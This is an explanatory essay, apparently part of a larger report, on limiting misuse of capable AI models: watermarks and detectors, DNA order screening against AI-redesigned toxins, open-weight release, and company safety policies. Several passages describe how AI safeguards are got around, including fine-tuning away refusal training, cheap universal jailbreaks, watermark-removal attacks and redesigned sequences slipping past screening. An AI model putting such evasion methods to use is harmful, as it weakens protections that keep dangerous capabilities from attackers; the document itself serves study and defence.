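In 2025 the AI policy researcher Helen Toner introduced the idea of "adaptation buffers". When AI first gains a new ability, only a few expensive models have it, but matching them becomes cheaper until many people can do so. The adaptation buffer is the time in between. Toner argues that society should use it to prepare, because trying to stop the ability from spreading is unlikely to work for long.

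Project Glasswing is an attempt to use such a buffer. Anthropic could decide who used Mythos Preview but had little control over when others would build something similar, so the useful period was about five months. That was long enough for Mozilla to repair hundreds of flaws, but not for open-source maintainers to work through the reports they had received by May, let alone for everyone to install the fixes.

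### Biological threats

Both theories are less encouraging about biology. A model that finds software flaws shows defenders what to repair, but a model that can help design a dangerous virus does not, because the human immune system can't be updated like software. In the calculation above, the share that defenders can repair within a few months is close to zero, so giving everyone a better model mostly helps attackers.

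Having the stronger model may not help defenders. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a very capable protein model that can't easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. The size of the advantage is uncertain because this is only one study, and there have been few real attacks to learn from.

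Publishing a weakness also helps defenders less in biology than in software. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes the legal scholar Peter Swire's argument that open software code helps defenders more than hackers, partly because programmers who learn of a flaw can fix it. An army that published a map of its landmines, by contrast, would learn little in return. Publishing a way to make a virus more dangerous is more like publishing that map if no treatment exists.

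Defenders can still use a buffer period in biology to improve ventilation, watch for new diseases and stockpile protective equipment. These measures work against many pathogens, including ones nobody has identified, so defenders can begin without early access to a dangerous model. But the measures take years to put in place. Vaccines target more specific threats and are also slow to develop. The first Covid-19 vaccines were authorised about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, roughly twice as long as the head start that Project Glasswing gave software defenders.

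## Can the products of a dangerous model be caught after they leave it?

Because biological defences are slow to prepare, it is important to stop a dangerous design before anyone builds it. Companies that make DNA to order can do this by screening their orders. Developers of text and image generators have tried something similar by releasing detectors for their models' output. Both checks happen after the model has produced its output, so they can still catch someone who has got past the model's safeguards.

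### Generators released with detectors

Researchers built Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, to study how to detect them. Given a headline about a link between vaccines and autism, Grover could write the rest of the story, and people trusted its articles more than disinformation written by humans. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) reported that a detector built from Grover itself could tell Grover's articles from real news with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best other detectors.

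Zellers and colleagues concluded that researchers should release strong generators publicly, because defenders need them to build good detectors. But a public release gives the generator to propagandists too, and they can edit its articles or switch to another model. Even a detector with 92% accuracy would raise mostly false alarms if fake articles were rare, for the same reason as with misuse classifiers.

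OpenAI released the largest version of its GPT-2 model in November 2019, together with a detector that caught about 95% of the model's text. The company warned that the detector wasn't accurate enough to use on its own. In January 2023, two months after launching ChatGPT, it released a classifier for text from many models. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. If half of a teacher's essays were AI-written, about a quarter of the essays it flagged would be written by humans. OpenAI withdrew the classifier in July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

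Detectors have improved greatly since OpenAI's 2023 result. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas compared three commercial detectors with an open-source one. The best commercial detector made almost no errors of either kind, even on very short passages and on text altered by software to seem more human. But such detectors rely on incidental patterns in models' writing, and a new model's writing may have different ones.

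### How a watermark works

A watermark avoids this problem by adding a pattern on purpose. Google DeepMind described the text version of its watermark, SynthID, in the journal *Nature* in 2024. A language model normally chooses each token at random, with likelier tokens coming up more often. SynthID slightly changes how that choice is made. A simplified version has three steps:

1. Software combines a secret key with the last few tokens of the text, and uses the result to give every possible next token a score of 0 or 1. The scores look like coin tosses to anyone without the key.
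2. The model draws two candidates for the next token, using its normal probabilities.
3. The candidate with the higher score goes into the text. If the scores are equal, the software picks one at random.

The real system uses more candidates and several rounds, like a knockout tournament. To test a text, someone with the key recalculates the scores and counts the 1s. About half the tokens in ordinary writing score 1. With two candidates, the share in watermarked text rises to three quarters where the candidates are different tokens, because the winner scores 0 only if both do. The share stays at half where both candidates are the same token.

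For a text of n tokens, the test measures how far the count is above what chance would produce:

**z = (number of 1s − n/2) ÷ (√n/2)**

Suppose the two candidates differ half the time. A watermarked text of 200 tokens would then contain about 125 tokens that score 1, instead of the 100 expected in an unmarked text. This gives a z of about 3.5, which an unmarked text would reach about once in 5,000 times. A watermarked text of 50 tokens gives a z of about 1.8, which an unmarked text would reach about once in 26. Short answers are therefore hard to identify, and so are answers with predictable wording, because the candidates rarely differ.

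Editing also weakens the signal. If someone rewrote the 200-token text so that only a third of its tokens still carried the pattern, z would fall to about 1.2, and about one unmarked text in eight would score at least that high. However, when Google tested the watermark on nearly 20 million Gemini answers, it found no noticeable difference in users' ratings.

Image watermarks can survive ordinary changes such as cropping and compression, but they are harder to protect against deliberate removal. In 2025 Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo presented UnMarker, an attack that worked without access to the detector. After the attack, even the most resistant watermark they tried was detectable in only 43% of images. Watermarks are therefore better suited to labelling content from people who aren't trying to hide its origin.

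A watermark also can't identify content from a generator that never added one. To the SynthID test, text from such a generator looks the same as human writing, so a negative result means only that the test found no SynthID mark. People who run an open-weight generator can simply switch the watermark off. The overall result is:

**share of AI content identified = share from participating generators × share of their marks detected**

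In a hypothetical case where 60% of fake images came from generators that mark their output, a detector that found 95% of the marks would identify 57% of the fakes. Raising the detection rate to 99% would add 2.4 percentage points, while raising the share of fakes that come from these generators to 90% would add 28.5. The 57% is optimistic for deliberate deception, because a forger can choose a generator that doesn't mark its output.

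### Laws on detection and marking

Two laws now try to increase participation. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) requires developers to offer a free detection tool if their generator has more than a million monthly visitors or users. The tool must let people check whether the developer's own system created or altered an image, video or audio recording, but it does not have to cover text. Developers must also offer users a visible label and put a hidden one in the content, according to the National Law Review.

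California's AI Transparency Act was originally due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but an amendment delayed it. The first duties took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). Large online platforms have duties from 1 January 2027, according to Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025).

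Each tool has to recognise only its own developer's content, so someone with a suspicious picture may have to try many of them. If 20 tools each wrongly matched 1% of genuine photographs, and their errors were independent, a genuine photograph would have an 18% chance of at least one false match. A shared tool would be more convenient, but developers would have to agree on a common mark or share their detectors.

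Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reports that systems that went on the market from 2 August 2026 had to comply at once, while older systems had until 2 December. Both dates have passed. According to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, content already in circulation before August needs no mark, although the European Commission recommends adding one where technically feasible. The Commission has also published guidelines and a voluntary code of practice.

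These laws should make most commercial AI content easier to identify. They will do less against organised propaganda, whose makers can use a generator that the laws don't cover or try to remove the mark. Once people expect AI pictures to carry marks, an unmarked picture might seem more trustworthy.

### How companies screen DNA orders

A scientist who wants to study a protein can order DNA that encodes it and receive a vial within days. Before making the DNA, many suppliers run software that compares the order with "sequences of concern", typically ones from dangerous pathogens or toxins. If the closest match is a sequence of concern, the supplier looks into the order. It may also check the customer, because vaccine laboratories have good reasons to order some of these sequences.

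The comparison needs a good list, but official lists mostly name organisms and toxins rather than their sequences. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, therefore built a shared database of sequences, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*. In 2025 the group spun off a consortium to develop a list of what screening should catch.

Comparing sequences works well for natural threats because related proteins usually have similar sequences. But AI design tools can propose a protein with a very different sequence that may still fold into the same shape and do the same job, so software that looks for familiar sequences can miss it. Microsoft compares this kind of redesign to paraphrasing a sentence, which changes the words but keeps the meaning.

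### Testing and repairing the screening software

In autumn 2023 Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, began to investigate whether AI-redesigned toxins could get past screening. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reported the results in *Science* two years later. The team used AI tools to produce about 76,000 designs based on 72 harmful proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. It then ran the designs through screening software without making any of the proteins.

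The software flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the redesigned ones. One tool caught only about 23% of the variants, and detection fell to zero for some groups of ricin variants, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. Most of the makers then updated their software.

Reports of the improvement differ because they count different designs. eWeek gives an average detection rate of 72% after the updates. The team's preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, gives 97%, but only for designs that computer measures suggested were more likely to work like the original protein. The 97% figure is more relevant to safety, since a toxin that doesn't work is harmless. But the average tool still missed about three in every 100 of the more worrying designs, and the figure depends on computer predictions of which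 designs were more likely to work.

Laboratory work has since made the threat look less immediate. *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* (Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues, 2025) notes that the severity of the original weakness was unclear because nobody had tested the designs in a laboratory. The researchers made redesigned versions of harmless proteins, since using real toxins would have been dangerous. The results suggest that current design tools may not be good enough to redesign a protein so that it gets past the updated software and still works. However, harmless proteins are an imperfect substitute for toxins.

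The team handled the weakness much as security researchers handle an unrepaired software flaw. It kept the work confidential, borrowed procedures from computer emergency response teams and, before publishing, told the people who could repair the screening software. It also withheld the most sensitive data from the *Science* paper. Researchers can request that data from the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva organisation that vets them and grants different levels of access. This lets other scientists check the work while keeping the data from attackers, provided IBBIS judges correctly whom to trust.

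### What the updated software still misses

*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, July 2026), a follow-up study, tested whether four updated tools could recognise short pieces of the redesigned sequences. It used about 700,000 pieces of potentially harmful designs and 170,000 pieces of harmless ones. Two tools remained reliable on pieces as short as about 50 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA. Of the other two, one missed too many harmful pieces and the other flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of both did better.

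The study scores each tool from −1 to 1, where 1 means every decision was right and 0 is no better than chance. At 50 nucleotides the tools scored between about 0.5 and 0.8. In a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless orders, a tool that got 90% of each right would score 0.8, and one that got 75% of each right would score 0.5. The protection a supplier provides therefore depends heavily on which software it uses.

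These scores probably overstate performance against the hardest designs, because the team included only sequences that at least three of the four tools had flagged in full during the earlier study. The follow-up therefore provides little evidence about the designs that most of the tools had already missed.

Wittmann and colleagues conclude that the updated tools work against widely used design software, but would become ineffective if future software could create working proteins with almost no resemblance to natural ones. Screening tools would then have to predict what a sequence does. *Beyond sequence similarity* (2026) proposes starting with toxins, whose effects are easier to predict than those of a whole pathogen. Such tools are in early development and none is ready for suppliers to use. Nobody knows whether a very short sequence contains enough information for a reliable prediction,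 so suppliers may also need to consider the customer and the rest of the order.

### Who has to screen?

Better screening software helps only when suppliers use it. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that IBBIS knows of more than 700 DNA suppliers worldwide, and that only 69 have screening that outsiders can identify. Those 69 are about 10% of suppliers but probably handle a much larger share of orders, because big companies are more likely to screen. Some of the others may screen without saying so.

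Even suppliers that screen can fail. Zakaria and colleagues cite a red-team exercise in which 36 of 38 suppliers shipped genetic material from the 1918 influenza virus to a made-up organisation that had no laboratory. They included 12 of the 13 consortium members tested, although members commit to screening. The result is worse than the 97% detection rate would suggest because the exercise tested the whole business, including its checks on customers, and not just the software.

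On 5 November 2026 the United States replaced its 2024 screening framework with a stricter policy. The nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) describes it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026). Once the policy is fully in force in October 2027, anyone with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must:

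- screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
- verify customers' identities
- report flagged orders to the authorities
- keep records for at least eight years.

NIST will also red-team suppliers and their software instead of relying on what suppliers say about themselves. New benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in a laboratory, will have to refuse jobs that verified software has not authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

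The main gap in screening is private buyers. An estimated 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* (2026), and suppliers that serve only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. Two bipartisan bills in Congress would extend the screening requirement. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in an open letter calling for a screening law, described in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI companies would benefit because the law would add a barrier between their models and a biological attack, at others' expense. The manufacturers support it even though they would bear much of the cost.

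*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of *Science*'s reporting, collects biosecurity experts' reactions to new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move from voluntary screening to verification but doubted that NIST would get enough money. Kevin Esvelt of MIT said the policy would make misuse harder, but that some of its terms were vague and its minimum length left a gap. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy doesn't cover benchtop machines already in use, and that there are ways to alter pathogens without ordering synthetic DNA.

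Other governments have mostly done less. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that Britain has voluntary guidance and China has no national policy, though some large Chinese suppliers follow the industry consortium's standards. The proposed EU Biotech Act would require every supplier in the EU to screen, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue, but the EU is not expected to adopt it before 2027. New Zealand's bill has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms.

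American rules can still affect foreign suppliers that want American customers. US buyers account for roughly 30 to 40% of the market, and Mehta and Hopkins think that rules covering all of them could reduce the risk from about half of global orders. The November policy covers only part of the US market, and a supplier could also choose to screen only its American orders.

### Comparing the two checks

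| | Detector or watermark | DNA order screening |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the check | The developer, or anyone who puts a file into its tool | The supplier, before it ships the DNA |
| Who has to pass through it | Nobody; a forger can use another generator and readers can skip the check | Customers of suppliers that screen |
| What can happen after a match | The reader learns where the content came from | The supplier can stop the order, question the customer and report it |
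| How quickly it can change | A developer can retrain a detector quickly, but a new watermark protects only later content | The software's maker can issue an update, but each supplier has to install it |

Screening is a stronger protection than detecting fake articles because an attacker needs a physical product, which a supplier can withhold. A fake article can do harm as soon as people read it, and nobody has to check it first. Screening also works whichever model, if any, the attacker used.

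The advantage depends on how many suppliers screen well. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) sets out the goals of Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds work on DNA security. By 2030, Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of companies to screen orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. If the 90% applies to suppliers that screen, a supplier picked at random would catch a dangerous order 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9). An attacker who knew which suppliers were weak could do much better than choosing at random, so Sentinel Bio also wants to keep that information hard to find. This secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to judge progress from what suppliers publish.

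Both checks are slow to update. For DNA screening, the repair time in the earlier model includes the time suppliers take to install an update. Regulation changes even more slowly. The US policy requires a review at least every four years, but Monrad and colleagues say technical advances in the six months before they wrote forced them to change their strategy. They warn that AI agents may make many current screening procedures inadequate unless the procedures are updated further.

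Google DeepMind's SynthID Bio, a new watermark for biology, combines the two checks. It hides a mark in AI-designed proteins, and in the company's tests the mark did not harm their function. *Innovation Enables Responsibility* (NTI, 2026) suggests that design tools with good safeguards could add the mark and DNA suppliers could look for it. The mark would then be a reason to trust an unfamiliar sequence, whereas a watermark on a fake picture is a reason to distrust the picture. An attacker would therefore want to forge the mark, or get a protected tool to produce something harmful, rather than remove it.

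SynthID Bio is still a proof of concept, and an honest scientist whose tool didn't add the mark would look the same as an attacker. Suppliers could use the mark to approve some orders faster, but they would still have to examine the rest. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2026) describes a free, automated system that would make screening cheaper for more suppliers. It predicts that screening will keep credible pandemic agents out of most people's reach for many years, but that advances in protein design will gradually erode this protection. Sentinel Bio, which has made DNA screening one of its main causes, says it would give screening a lower priority if screening stopped being robust enough. It has already started a second programme to look for misuse elsewhere, beginning with contract laboratories, automated laboratories and suppliers of live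 pathogens.

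## What protection is left when a model can be copied or replaced by another?

DNA screening works whichever model an attacker used. Most other protective systems are tied to a single model, and they do nothing against an attacker who has a copy without them or another sufficiently capable model. Such copies are easiest to get when a developer publishes a model's weights, the parameters it learned in training, because anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model.

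### What the download leaves behind

A downloaded model runs on hardware the user chooses, so classifiers on the developer's servers cannot screen the requests it receives. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK AI Security Institute, points out that the developer also permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users, improve the safeguards on existing copies, or withdraw the model.

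Some developers publish guard models, which are separate classifiers that people can download and run beside the main model. Meta's Llama Guard is one example. A guard model helps a company that wants to stop its own customers from misusing a chatbot, but a malicious user running their own copy of the main model can leave the guard out.

Refusal training stays in the weights when a model is copied, but further training can remove it. A model learns chemistry from a vast amount of text, and its developer then uses far fewer examples to teach it which chemistry questions to refuse. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that describes this later training as a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on a small number of harmful examples can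 undo it. Users can even weaken it by accident when they train a model on their own data for harmless purposes.

Removing a model's refusals takes some skill, but only one person or team has to do it. Tse and colleagues warn that a professional team can publish an altered model that ordinary users download and run. Attackers may not even need an altered model, since AISI found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of recent open-weight models on cyberattacks.

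### Stolen weights and copied answers

Someone who steals the weights of a closed model can run it without the developer's classifiers, monitoring and account checks. Every safeguard on a developer's servers therefore depends on keeping the weights secure. A thief may keep the weights private, which limits how many attackers have them, but the developer can't recall the stolen copy.

The hardware needed to run a large model is some obstacle to misusing it. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, holding them in memory would take 35 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each. For this reason, Tse and colleagues think well-resourced groups pose most of the risk from altered versions of the largest models. But attackers can rent access to an open-weight model hosted by someone else. AISI estimated that a long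 simulated attack cost $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed Claude Opus 4.6.

Distillation means training a new model on another model's answers. It requires many requests but no access to the original's weights, and the new model can gain some of the original's abilities without its classifiers. Safeguards on the original offer some protection, because an answer that a classifier blocks can't be used to train the new model.

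The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3 may have been relatively weak at hacking because it was distilled from Anthropic's Fable, which withholds its best answers to many cyber requests. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of distilling Fable. This explanation is only a hypothesis, and Fable 5 had been available for only about 18 days when Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Any such gap also closed quickly. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, solved 81% of the tasks in the company's exploit-writing test, up from 33.3% for Kimi K3.

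### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can try to give a model safeguards that survive copying. One approach, tamper-resistant training, changes a finished model so that its safeguards are harder to remove. Progress has been slow, and O'Brien and colleagues report that attackers could consistently undo existing methods within a few hundred steps of further training.

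The alternative is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers worked with biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. They prepared the data and models in four steps:

1. A language model extracted key terms from about 24,000 documents on these subjects.
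2. Software searched the training data for documents that contained at least two of the terms, which turned out to be about 8% of the main collection.
3. The strong filter removed all of these documents. A weaker version used a small classifier to keep the harmless ones in the last stage of training, which reduced the share removed at that stage from 9.4% to 5.0%.
4. Each model, including one with no filtering, trained on 550 billion tokens.

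Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general subjects. On the weapons-related questions, they scored no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately, which stopped them from comparing the choices for clues. In the original four-choice test, always picking the longest answer scored 46%.

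O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed, using about 300 million tokens of relevant text over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this as models whose protection had been added after training. One of these later protections, called circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful subjects. Further training on harmless encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

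Even the long attack cost only roughly $100, based on about 17 hours on two graphics processors at an illustrative $3 per processor-hour. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be the larger obstacle, since the dataset and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to make. A government could easily afford that amount, and if one group published its retrained model, nobody else would have to pay.

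Filtering also fails if the attacker can supply the missing information. When the team included a summary of a relevant paper in the prompt, the filtered models could use it to answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence in the study stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can search for the information already has much of what the model would provide. This is less reassuring if the model is very capable, because it could help the person understand and combine what they find.

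The models in the experiment were small and answered factual questions. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters, and a model of that size might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary science.

### Later experiments on filtering

Removing whole documents from training data also removes harmless material. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead removed individual tokens, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With whole-document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Retraining the token-filtered model to match an unfiltered one took 13 times as much text as undoing "unlearning", a method that suppresses knowledge after training.

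In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression, adjusting the model at regular intervals during training to make it worse at predicting medical text. For a model with about 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to undo this, compared with 0.10 million for filtering alone. The advantage grew with model size, from three times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text the model had trained on.

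These figures seem to contradict the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* because the studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted the protection as undone when the model could predict the text of medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether its models could answer questions. A model may pick up the vocabulary and style of medical papers well before it learns the facts.

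Some developers already filter the training data for biological models. Evo 2, a DNA model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, and ESM3-open was trained without many viral proteins. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), nobody had previously tested how well this protection resists tampering in such models.

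Hacking is harder to filter out because it depends so much on ordinary programming. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot found its model getting better at exploiting flaws, although the company had not set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in two later stages of training and removed it from both. The released version solved 81.0% of the exploit tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the material left in. The cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Cutting security material from the start of training might have done more, but a model that can repair complicated code already has much of the skill needed to attack it.

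### The weakest-model argument

An attacker whom one service refuses can try another. One developer's safeguards therefore reduce total harm only to the extent that its model would have helped more than the best substitute. If every blocked attacker switches to that substitute, then:

**attacks prevented = attackers blocked × (protected model's success rate − substitute's success rate)**

In an example with invented numbers, 100 people a month attempt a certain attack. With the best model and no safeguards, 30 would succeed. The developer's safeguards block 95 of the 100, and those 95 then use the best substitute.

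| Best substitute | Its success rate | Monthly successes with safeguards on the best model | Successes prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| A search engine | 2% | 3.4 | 26.6 |
| A weaker, unprotected model | 10% | 11 | 19 |
| A later, unprotected equal | 30% | 30 | 0 |

If an equally capable model arrives after four months, the safeguards will have prevented 76 attacks while the weaker model was the best substitute. If it arrives after seven months, they will have prevented 133.

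As long as the weaker model is the best substitute, improving the stronger model's safeguards does little. Blocking 99 attackers instead of 95 would prevent fewer than one further attack a month. Halving the weaker model's usefulness to attackers, perhaps through better data filtering, would prevent almost five. The substitute could also be a commercial model rather than an open-weight one, since FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for one commercial model at an average cost of $58.

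The calculation is pessimistic in one respect, because some blocked attackers will give up or get caught before they find a substitute. Companies could also use it as an excuse to remove safeguards. If two companies with equally capable protected models both did so because attackers could use the other's model, they would create the danger that each had assumed it couldn't prevent.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

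UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American testing institutes, examined Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reported that its weights were available. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests. In ExploitBench, a model tries to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. "The Last Ones" is a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

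The table includes the US average on ExploitBench from Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws used to run any code the attacker chose | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Steps completed in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

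The institutes switched off the US models' safeguards for these tests, so the difference between the columns roughly measures how much cyber capability the safeguards kept from attackers. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

Kimi K3 may be more dangerous than its average results suggest. It completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models did so in six and seven. At a one-in-ten success rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas a real company might notice the failed attempts. The security firm Irregular also found Kimi K3 much more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks, although Kimi K3 produced no verified solutions on a harder set of tasks (*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive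 Security Benchmarks*).

The number of months by which open-weight models trail closed ones is the more useful measure for defenders. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from four months earlier on short cyber tasks and one from almost seven months earlier on simulated network attacks. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. CAISI separately judged GLM-5.2's cyber ability to be similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was about four months older.

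Newer models fit this range. GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview about five months after Project Glasswing began. Moonshot says Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Together, these estimates suggest a gap in cybersecurity of roughly three to seven months. A short delay can still mean a large difference in ability, because the best closed models improved quickly in 2026. The estimates are weak evidence about biology, where the gap could be longer or shorter.

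### The case for open release

Open weights help defenders too. A hospital or bank can run the model on its own computers, adapt it to its systems, and search for flaws without sending confidential code to an AI company. Defenders also don't have to pass an access check or deal with an overcautious classifier. They can't lose the model in the middle of their work, as users of Mythos 5 did in June when it was withdrawn. According to Maier, Moonshot argues that open access especially helps teams that check old code, which rarely gets a security review.

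Supporters of open release also want people to judge a new model by its marginal risk, meaning the harm that comes from its uplift. In Moonshot's October figures, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, solved 85.7% of the tasks in an exploit test. The uncut Kimi K3.1 Pro would have beaten it by 4.8 percentage points, while the released version scored 4.7 points lower. On this measure, the cuts turned what would have been the best open model for attackers into one that added little. The released version could still solve some tasks that V4.1-Flash can't, and the test covers only one kind of attack.

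Moonshot also defends its release by pointing out that closed models are stronger, but attackers can't freely use a closed model whose safeguards work. A fair comparison is with the tools attackers can get, including other open-weight models and closed models with known jailbreaks.

Even with the right baseline, small increases in risk can add up. If ten successive open models each raised attackers' success rate by two percentage points, the rate would rise from 10% to 30% even though no single release looked dangerous. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers review the cumulative trend as well as each new model. They also recommend judging an open-weight model by what a skilled team could make it do after retraining, and setting a lower limit on its dangerous capabilities than on a closed model's.

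One of the two organisations behind the framework is Z.AI, formerly Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models. The framework cites Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example. Selected security partners tested the model first, then more people got access through Z.AI's own service, and the company published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Until then, it could still have decided against publishing them.

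## What evidence would show that safeguards are strong enough for release?

A developer that wants to release a dangerous model has to decide how much protection the model needs, then show that its safeguards provide that much. Most large developers have written rules for the first step. The second step is harder because safeguards may fail only when somebody attacks them.

### Capability thresholds

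Developers usually promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold, a specified level of dangerous ability. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of 12 companies. All 12 include measures against misuse of a released model, nine set capability thresholds, and nine include conditions for stopping a release.

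OpenAI's 2025 policy has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches "High" if it meaningfully helps novices create a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it can carry out the whole process through connected equipment without human help. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing a model that reaches High, and during development as well if the model reaches Critical.

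OpenAI compares the help a model gives with the help people could get from tools in 2021. Because this baseline is fixed, a rival's release can't make OpenAI's next model look less dangerous, whereas it could make a jailbreak look less severe on Anthropic's severity scale. The fixed baseline also shows how risk adds up across models, even when each increase would look harmless compared with the previous model.

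OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which leaves room for judgement. An internal group recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leaders can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

Stein-Perlman (2025) points out in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all allowed themselves to weaken their safeguards if competitors didn't match them. OpenAI's conditions for doing so included announcing the change and staying more protective than the competitor.

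A company can also change a rule just before it starts to apply. In May 2025, shortly before Anthropic first had to meet its security standard, it excluded more kinds of insider from the attackers the standard had to stop. Its original policy committed it to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate protection in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy around published safety goals and reports that quantify the risk from all its released models. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises people had relied on, and that the new policy's main design principle is flexibility.

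OpenAI was rewriting its safety policy in August 2026 as its Astra model approached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Outsiders can't put much trust in a limit that the company can move by itself, even though companies can have good reasons to revise rules written before they knew what their models would be like.

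### When the model can no longer be called harmless

A developer can justify a release by showing that the model lacks dangerous abilities or that safeguards keep attackers from using them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of 2025 allowed release on either ground. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) observed that developers were then relying largely on the first ground, known as an inability argument.

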